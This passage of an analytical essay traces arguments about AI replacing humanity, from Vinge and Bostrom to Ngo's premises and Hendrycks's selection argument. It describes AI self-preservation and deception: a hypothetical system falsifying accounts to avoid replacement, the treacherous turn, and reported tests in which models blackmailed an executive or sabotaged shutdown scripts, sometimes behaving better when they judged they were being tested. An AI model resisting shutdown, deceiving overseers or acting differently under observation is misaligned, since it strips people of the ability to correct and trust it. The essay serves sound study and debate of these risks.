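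In October 2000, Dixon (2000) still described the article to readers in Princeton as a "controversial cover story" in *Manifest Technology*. Joy had hoped for a much larger discussion and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up, but people who already knew of the dangers told him that his worries were "old hat". He also suggested little that AI researchers could do about the danger except stop working. By 2009, some of them remembered him mainly as someone who had got the future wrong. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he had considered both Joy and Kurzweil "far off in their predictions".

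### Vinge, Yudkowsky and a few philosophers

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, had made a more focused case at a NASA symposium in March 1993, seven years before Joy. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He calls this event the Singularity because our present ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

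Vinge points out that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still, he argues, would leave us behind as we left the animals behind. He thinks Good saw this runaway process but missed its most disturbing consequence, that a machine like Good's would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

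He doubts that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. If you were a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly than you did, you could surely, over years of your own time, think of helpful advice that would also set you free. He doesn't trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build the unrestricted kind. For the same reason, he expects that a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else builds the machine first. If he is right, relinquishment would fail, but he assumes that countries could not agree on a ban and enforce it. He also says little about why the machine would try to escape, which is the divergence step.

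Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if single brain cells compute far more than most people think, the hardware of 1993 might be ten billion times too weak, and progress would level off before anything "woke up". The AI Futures Project's forecasts fall within Vinge's period, which has not yet ended.

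In July 2000, three months after Joy's article, Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner. According to the institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, Yudkowsky realised over the next three years that such a machine would not automatically share human values. The institute then turned to the problem now known as alignment.

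The institute remained tiny. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that it abandoned a new programming language in 2003, held a yearly conference from 2006, and lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees in 2009. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it spent about $500,000 a year. Half came from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. It had four full-time employees, of whom Yudkowsky was the best paid at $80,000, and a few research fellows who got room and board.

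Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that this group could do anything about it. He noticed that the people who should have been best able to judge its arguments mostly seemed to ignore them. The group's staff answered that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal and had found none. Karnofsky had already recognized that an argument may go unanswered either because it is good or because nobody qualified has bothered to answer it.

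In May 2012 Karnofsky published a longer critique. He thought a superintelligence built on an elaborate theory of friendliness would still go wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, since one small error could ruin everything and nobody could test the system first. He preferred "tool" AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. He also thought the institute had never justified the sudden jump to general intelligence that its scenario depended on.

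Karnofsky's point about tools was good, and he was right that the institute had hardly discussed it. But a tool that only gives advice is less useful than one that also carries it out, and companies have since built AI agents that do both. Karnofsky later became far more worried, and argued in Cold Takes that AIs no smarter than people could defeat us. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was among those who commented on Karnofsky's draft in 2012.

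Academic support came mostly from philosophers. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed. Later a philosopher, a scientist and Tallinn proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, to study risks that could end the human species. The centre's announcement begins with Good's 1965 paper.

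### What the experts concluded in 2009

The field's largest professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did look into the question once. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them leaders of the field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for splicing genes.

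*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

Horvitz and Selman do not give that explanation in their summary. They come closest when they contrast AI with biology in 1975, when researchers faced a sudden new power to alter genes. AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its scientists called the pace somewhat disappointing. That was a fair reason to see no emergency, but it gave little reason to think that machines would remain under control once they became much more capable, whenever that happened.

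The panel still wanted research on how to check the full range of things a complex system might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely it was. They also foresaw that criminals and hostile governments might use AI for cyberattacks. The panel was not unanimous. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, reports that David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, said computers would definitely out-think humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades.

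Andrew Ng, another member of the panel, made the best-known statement of the mainstream view. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* is based on an interview he gave in February 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and had previously built AI at Google. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, Mars might be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but nobody could do anything useful about it today. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison the next year.

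Ng supported it with an example from translation. Systems like Baidu's had been trained on nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than a person who had seen a fraction as much. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. That inference was reasonable, but those ideas might not take centuries to find. Ng himself said he did not know whether the danger was hundreds or thousands of years away, and someone that uncertain should not rule out the possibility that it is only decades away.

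Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars also assumes that the problem will arrive slowly. A colony would fill up over generations, so its people could see it happening and build more housing. Good and Vinge expected machines to improve so quickly that there would be little time to start work on the problem once it was obvious. Ng's comparison works only if they were wrong, and he did not argue that they were.

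### Hawking and the open letter

Ng was responding to several famous people who had just become alarmed. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned in an article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In an interview broadcast on 2 December that year, the BBC asked Hawking about the new system he used to speak. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his answer that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the longer quotation in Rappler, he expected AI to redesign itself ever faster, so humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded".

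This was Good's argument in two sentences, with the control and divergence steps left out. But few scientists were better known than Hawking, and others were voicing concern too. Musk had told his Twitter followers that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) compared the alarm to newspaper stories of the 1940s about electronic brains that would reduce people to "degenerate serfs", and complained that pundits usually overstated how far AI had come since Turing.

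AI researchers acted more quietly. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tegmark had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. On 11 January it released an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included over 70 researchers, among them the founders of Google DeepMind. Horvitz signed, as did Thomas Dietterich and Margaret Boden, who had also served on the 2009 panel. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed too. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now shows 11,251 signatures.

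The signatories called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not mention replacement or extinction. Somebody who worried only about biased software or autonomous weapons could sign without accepting Vinge's argument, so the letter is weak evidence that researchers had accepted it. But it does show that by 2015 they could discuss AI safety in public alongside people who accepted the argument. Four days later, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, about twenty times what the Singularity Institute had been spending in a year.

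### Good and bad reasons for the neglect

Before 2015 researchers had good reasons for working on something else. Their reasons for being confident that no danger existed were much weaker.

Failed forecasts were the most obvious reason for doubt. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Moravec had already moved his dates once. A researcher who had heard such promises for decades could sensibly ignore the next one. But a wrong date is little evidence that something will never happen, and McAllester showed that one could expect the event without giving a date. The sceptics were also poor forecasters. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman admits that his field had not anticipated the success of neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, and that many researchers had moved away from them.

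The best reason for waiting was that existing systems were too weak to study. Nobody in 2009 could test whether a capable machine would deceive its makers, because none existed. Selman's account of why opinion changed supports this explanation. He says a good fraction of researchers became more concerned mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear, and he doesn't credit any new argument.

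Even so, researchers could already have worked on the problem. Wiener had learned a lot about control from a program that played draughts, and the Singularity Institute was asking how a machine could rewrite its own code and still keep the same goal. The AAAI panel recommended research on checking what systems might do. The weakness of existing systems justified keeping the field small, but anyone who gave the danger even a 5 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years should have wanted more than a handful of people working on it.

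Science fiction did a good deal of harm to the idea's credibility. Horvitz and Selman trace public fears to novels and films, and Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were replacing religion with something like the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Readers are right to be wary of stories about salvation and doom, since people enjoy them whether or not they are true. But AI researchers were well able to check the argument itself, and its earlier use in fiction didn't make it wrong.

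The films also led people to answer the wrong question. Ng told his interviewer that he saw no path for software to "turn evil" and that most people he talked to did not think AI was on the way to consciousness. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without being evil or conscious. As late as May 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) began by comparing real robots with the deadly ones in films. A clumsy robot is good evidence that no Terminator is coming soon, but much weaker evidence about software that thinks well and has no body.

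Careers and money probably mattered, though the evidence is thin. Joy wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers", and before 2015 there were very few places to study them full time. This helps explain why so few people worked on the problem, but it explains the panel's verdict less well. The association had asked its members to consider the question, and senior researchers risked little by calling the danger plausible. Money is also a weak explanation for the first signatures on the open letter, which appeared before Musk announced his grants.

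Another reason, according to Selman, is that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, and Joy, who called himself a generalist, were outsiders, but the longer history includes Turing, Minsky and Moravec, who were all insiders. It was reasonable for Karnofsky, who said he knew very little about AI research, to want endorsements from experts before he recommended a charity. The experts had less excuse for relying on credentials, because they could judge the argument for themselves.

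Finally, some of the people who most firmly expected machines to replace humans were looking forward to it. Moravec was cheerful about it, Hillis said he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200, and the Singularity Institute began as an attempt to speed up the machines' arrival. Their attitude left few believers to give a warning and made the warning easier to confuse with a promise, though it can't explain why other researchers doubted that replacement would happen. Horvitz's comparison with the Rapture fits Kurzweil, who hoped for near immortality, much better than it fits Joy, who wanted people to stop developing the technology.

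## The second species argument: Bostrom, Russell and Ngo

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for worrying about superintelligent machines. Musk recommended it in the same Twitter post in which he called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

The book's best-known comparison is with gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. According to the Oxford Martin School's description of *Superintelligence* (2014), our fate would likewise come to depend on what superintelligent machines did. Small biological differences were enough to produce the gap between gorillas and humans. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, notes that the two species share almost 98 per cent of their genes, and Bostrom (2014) attributes the human leap in ability to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological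 organization". He sees no reason for machines to stop at human level, which he calls "Humanville Station", and expects progress to continue past it without slowing down.

AI researchers could dismiss Bostrom, a philosopher, as another outsider more easily than they could Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook. More than 1,300 universities use it, according to the publisher's note to Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). In that book Russell calls the comparison "the gorilla problem". In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once some machines are much more intelligent than they are.

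### Ngo's four premises

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument "second species" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work. Ngo thought that the early arguments fitted modern machine learning badly and that the newer ones were brief and scattered, so he tried to rebuild the case without taking anything for granted. He worried that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

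Ngo claims there is a significant chance of all four of the following, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The last column shows how he ranks the premises in his conclusion, by how much he trusts each one if the earlier ones are true.

| Ngo's premise, in his order | Step of the four-step argument | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | Capability | Highest |
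| Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals | Divergence | Lowest |
| Their goals will conflict with ours | Divergence | Third |
| They will gain control of humanity's future | Control | Second |

Ngo's argument has no separate premise that machines would be independent of people. The argument doesn't need one if Cotra is right that machines could hold control while people still did the physical work for them.

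Ngo is least confident in the two of the four premises that concern the machines' goals. Butler never said what his machines would do with their supremacy. Bostrom tried to fill this gap in 2012 with two general claims about goals, and most later versions of the argument rely on them.

### Intelligence does not choose the goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine could want to count grains of sand for ever, although many people feel it would see that this was pointless.

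Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill works the same way whatever the end is. A navigation program can find a route to a hospital or to a bank that its user intends to rob, and a better program finds faster routes to both. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

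Some philosophers would object that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that even if this is so, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp those truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he may still plan extremely well, and a machine's power would come from its ability to plan.

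In *The New York Times* in 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that human intelligence is closely tied to our emotions, desires and sense of self, and that one can't simply separate it from them and attach a strange goal to it. She also thought that a machine without the common sense to understand what its instructions meant would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent.

The usual reply is that one can understand what somebody wants without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victim. But Mitchell's objection has become stronger in one respect. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually interpret a carelessly worded request as the person meant it. The old stories about machines that follow orders too literally, such as Wiener's broom, describe these models poorly.

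Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, which begins with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither shows that the machines people actually build will have bad goals. If they are right, we can't assume that an intelligent machine will be kind, so someone has to make it kind.

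### Why power helps with almost any goal

Bostrom's other claim is that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same things along the way. He calls this instrumental convergence, and the standard explanation of divergence relies on it. Four of the five things he lists are survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, each of which usually helps an agent achieve its goal. The fifth is keeping the goal itself. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he would be perfectly happy afterwards, because the children would be worse off. For the same reason, a machine would have some incentive to stop people from changing its final goal.

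Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that if such a machine wanted the resources people live on, we might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with us.

Bostrom qualifies the idea in ways that people who repeat it tend to leave out. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent competing with others as strong as itself may lose more by expanding than it gains. An agent might also change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Bostrom claims that power is useful for many goals in many situations, but he leaves open how much power a given agent would seek.

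Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't automatically solve the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, since each check makes it very slightly more certain that there are 32. But he says this happens only if the machine gives no weight to the resources it uses. If it gave any weight at all to the electricity, it would soon stop. Designers could therefore prevent the endless checking in this example by combining a limited goal with a penalty for using resources, provided they can get such a goal into the machine.

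### A company's profit

Suppose a furniture company puts an AI system in charge and tells it to maximise profit over the next ten years. Suppose also that this is the system's final goal, which is a large assumption.

At first the system sets better prices and wastes less wood. Later it finds sources of profit that nobody meant it to look for, such as contracts that customers can hardly cancel and timber from illegally cleared forests. Economists call this kind of damage an externality. In a 2019 debate about these ideas, Russell said he was making essentially the economists' point, because a system that maximises one thing has no reason to protect whatever its objective leaves out. A greedy human manager might do the same, and inspectors and courts can deal with both.

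The distinctive danger arises when the directors become uneasy and decide to install a more cautious system. The present system expects to make £100 million if it stays in charge and expects its successor to make £60 million. It could try to keep its place by sending the directors false accounts. If they found out, the scandal would leave the company with only £20 million.

If the system is not very capable and the trick has a 10 per cent chance of working, lying is worth £28 million on average and honesty is worth £60 million, so the system lets the directors replace it. If the system is far more capable and the trick has a 90 per cent chance of working, lying is worth £92 million. Lying becomes the better choice when the chance rises above 50 per cent, even though the system's goal is the same and only its ability has changed.

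Bostrom calls such a change the treacherous turn. In the extract printed as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes researchers who test an AI in a closed environment, see it behave better the more intelligent it becomes, and conclude that it is safe to release. "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous," he writes. A trustworthy system would behave well in tests, but so would an untrustworthy one that could tell it was still too weak to succeed. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute by watching how machines behave. Researchers would have to look inside the system, or test it when it wrongly believes it could succeed.

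A dishonest AI manager at the furniture company is still a long way from replacing humans. To do that, the system would have to be so capable that the directors, the police and everybody else's AI together could not stop it. Writers who expect this usually assume an intelligence explosion. Without one, replacement would require many companies' systems to escape control at around the same time, or people to hand over control without being deceived into it.

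The company could prevent the lie in several ways. If outside accountants see the bank statements, the trick is less likely to work, though a more capable system needs more capable accountants. If the system has to maximise profit for this quarter only, it gains little by blocking a replacement that arrives next year. The designers could also count deceiving the directors as a loss of £50 million. Even a successful lie would then be worth only £50 million, so honesty would be better however clever the system gets. But the system's idea of deception would have to match the directors', or it might send them a report that contains only true sentences but leaves out the most important page.

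Russell has a different remedy. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to achieve. He thinks people can almost never write down everything they care about, as in stories about genies where the third wish is to undo the first two. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes a machine that has to pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. Such a system would treat the directors' decision to replace it as evidence that it had misunderstood what they wanted, and so would have a reason to accept the decision. It would lose that reason if it became sure that it understood their interests better than they did.

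The example also differs from the way people now make AI. Developers reward a model for good answers in training rather than writing a goal into it, and a company later gives it instructions in ordinary language. Ngo says that the objective used in training is better understood as a tool for shaping the system's motivations than as a statement of the goals it will have. The worry is then more that training may leave the system with aims nobody chose or has noticed than that someone will give it a badly worded order to maximise profit.

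### "Why would we be so stupid?"

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Russell, LeCun, Zador and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio then argued about it online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves their exchange.

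Russell describes a mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even though it has no hatred, ambition or fear of death. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", and within the model he is right.

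Zador objects that the model leaves out everything that would make pressing the button a bad idea. Real people retaliate, and they might build protector robots that are at least as well armed. A robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear from them could also protect itself in many ways that harm nobody, for example by putting a barrier around its off switch. Russell answers that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. His argument is stronger here, because a robot that leaves everyone alive and cannot be stopped would still have taken a decision away from them. But Zador is right that we can't learn from the model how often harming people would be the best plan in the real world.

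LeCun's main objection is that no sensible person would build such a robot. He thinks engineers would put safeguards in the objective, as they put brakes in cars, along with a way to add more when something goes wrong. He also says that designers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas society can influence people only through education and law. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years before, and Russell replied that Facebook must therefore have put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

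The example supports both of them. Intelligent people did choose a bad objective for a powerful system, as Russell says, and they noticed and changed it, as LeCun says. The example leaves open whether people could still correct the mistake if the system were capable enough to resist. LeCun thinks that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This would be very reassuring if the guard machine were trustworthy, but building a trustworthy guard is a smaller version of the original problem. It may be an easier version, since a guard needs much less information about human wishes than a system that runs a company.

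Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not, given what was at stake. On that reading, they differ partly about how much risk is acceptable. Ngo makes a related point with an analogy of Russell's. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people might doubt it and still think it worth preparing. But Ngo also thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent, there would probably be some basic confusion in the argument, which researchers should clear up first.

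### How far the gorilla comparison holds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, says the second species argument is "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as a way of prompting the intuition that "chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." The chimpanzees' position differs from ours in at least three important ways.

Humans did not come to dominate gorillas through individual intelligence alone, since a single person in the forest without tools or training could not do so. AI Impacts lists the objection that people owe their dominance to communication and to the knowledge they store in culture and artefacts. It adds that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over anyone. Bostrom also mentions accumulated culture in explaining human success. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that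 chimpanzees can hardly begin to understand human science or politics, but that science gives us the concepts to understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. He attributes this ability as much to cultural evolution as to biology.

This objection is right about history, and it should make us doubt that one brilliant machine could take over through intelligence alone. It is much less reassuring about large numbers of machines. They start with most of the culture that people have written down, and they can copy what one of them learns to all the others, as Turing saw in 1951. Ngo expects copying, learning from one another and improving one another to matter a great deal between human-level AI and superintelligence. Vinding's point about understanding is also weaker than it looks, because a programmer can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every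 time.

Part of the objection still holds, because human power lies largely in institutions, which gorillas did not have. People own the land, command the armies and make the laws, and a machine would have to gain control of these things by force, persuasion or purchase, or be given it.

Gorillas also did not design us, whereas we are designing the machines. The Oxford Martin School's description calls this our one advantage, because "we get to make the first move". It is probably the most important of the three differences, because people can choose what to build, test it and refuse to release it.

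How much this advantage helps depends on whether designers can control what they are designing. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this by imagining humans who have been aligned with ants. In the first of his fictional memoirs, a man building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, grabs his spear and runs to kill an anteater, caring more about its death than about his own safety. Conitzer tries several kinds of alignment, and none seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. Because his humans are entirely loyal, the difficulty is deciding what loyalty to an ant should mean. We are better placed than the ants because we can explain what we want and complain when we don't get it, but we too would be judging plans we only partly understood.

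The last difference is that evolution gave humans their drives. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and no machine has done so. LeCun argues that subgoals an agent works out for itself are much weaker than built-in drives. As evidence he cites orangutans, which are intelligent but live mostly alone and don't try to dominate one another. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence by itself leads to conquest. But orangutans don't plan ten years ahead, so they are poor evidence about an agent that does.

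The history of gorillas also suggests that a drive to dominate isn't necessary. People rarely harmed gorillas in order to rule them, but they did persistently pursue farmland, timber and meat. Ngo concedes that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence, and that his own arguments about the goals of AIs may rely too much on treating them like people. For that reason, he trusts the premise about large-scale goals least.

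### What current models do in tests

Researchers have begun to test this premise on real models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it with a system that has a different goal. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

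Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, so the result fits Bostrom's prediction. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious move and one of few available, and the models had been trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, and the researchers knew of no real case. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, which is part of what Bostrom feared.

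Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish studied a simpler case in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models to solve a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could alter the program that carried out the shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several sometimes sabotaged the program, some in up to 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

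The models may have been trying to finish the task rather than to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment. They suspected that the instruction to complete the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence against a survival drive in those models. It is less reassuring about Russell's argument, because his coffee robot resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish.

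None of these experiments shows that a model carries a large-scale goal from one task to the next, as Ngo's premise requires. Each model pursued a goal that somebody had just given it, within a single short episode. Even when models broke into real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they were pursuing tasks that their testers had set. Stronger evidence would be a model that acquired money or access, or copied itself, across many unrelated jobs that didn't call for it. If researchers found no such behavior in much more capable models that worked for months at a time, and could rule out that the models were hiding it, Ngo's least certain premise would look doubtful.

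### Where the experts part

LeCun and Russell agreed about more than their tone suggested, and a study first released in December 2025 indicates that this is typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's opinion about AI risk into premises and classify these as facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82 per cent).

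The table covers root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. It compares them with how common each kind of premise was in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

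The speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and why, and much less about the present state of AI or what would be good. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic guests, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe, and that keeping AI safe forever would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years.

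In Ngo's terms, these two questions belong mainly to the premise about control. The study also found a dispute about his premises on goals. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Some optimists answered that AI will lack the drives that would make it harm us, because people, not evolution, design it. Koçak and colleagues summarise the whole debate as "emergence versus design", meaning whether makers can foresee and control how AI behaves.

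The percentages depend on language models' judgements about what kind of claim each premise is and about premises that speakers left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts, and successionists, who would welcome replacement, may be rare among them. The broad pattern is still plausible, because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that their disagreement came more from forecasts and causes than from morals.

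This dispute has a better chance of ending than a dispute about values, because forecasts can be publicly proven wrong. One of the optimists' most common arguments, made by 10 speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The interviews ran from April 2018 to March 2026, and the measurements that METR published that autumn have made this argument much harder to maintain. LeCun's other arguments do not depend on it, since a superintelligent machine could arrive soon and its makers could still know how to control it.

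## Replacement through competition, without a machine revolt

Even if LeCun is right that engineers will know how to control the machines they build, companies and armies would still be competing with one another when they chose which machines to use and how much to leave to them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this competition could end with machines in charge even if nobody intends it. He works out in detail an idea that Butler had sketched when he blamed the market for the rise of the machines.

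### Which machines spread

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection. The members of a population have to differ (variation), later members have to resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants have to spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

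He thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an agent, so there will be many kinds. Developers reuse the code, data and designs of earlier models, which is enough for retention even if they never copy a model exactly. They will also copy the agents that do well and drop the others.

Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The loose agents can do everything the strict ones can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. If one agent in a hundred is loose at the start, and companies copy loose agents 10 per cent more often than strict ones in each generation, about half of all agents will be loose after 48 generations. This can happen without any company planning it, and 48 generations of software need not take long.

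Hendrycks expects other traits to spread in the same way. A company will hesitate to remove an agent that runs the payroll and orders the supplies, so agents like this will last longer than those that do one separate job. Agents that seem useful will sell even if they aren't. An agent can often do its job better with more money and influence, so its owner has a reason to provide them.

He calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread, often in ways that disadvantage others. By this definition, an AI that takes over a typist's job may have acted selfishly even if it has no concept of a typist. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish machines will spread, but it also makes the result less alarming, because a machine can be selfish in this sense and still let people switch it off.

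Owners could look for harmful traits and remove them, but Hendrycks thinks competition will discourage this. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after a year without a mistake, checking looks like a waste of money. The pressure is greater in war. He imagines leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war if they hold back. They might well accept the risk, and their enemies would face the same choice.

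Butler had expected machines to look after us because they would need us. Hendrycks agrees that need can produce cooperation, but he thinks machines' need for us will not last. Animals often help those who can return the favour or who share their genes. Machines far more capable than people would gain little by helping us, and they would share no genes with us.

### Dogs and wolves

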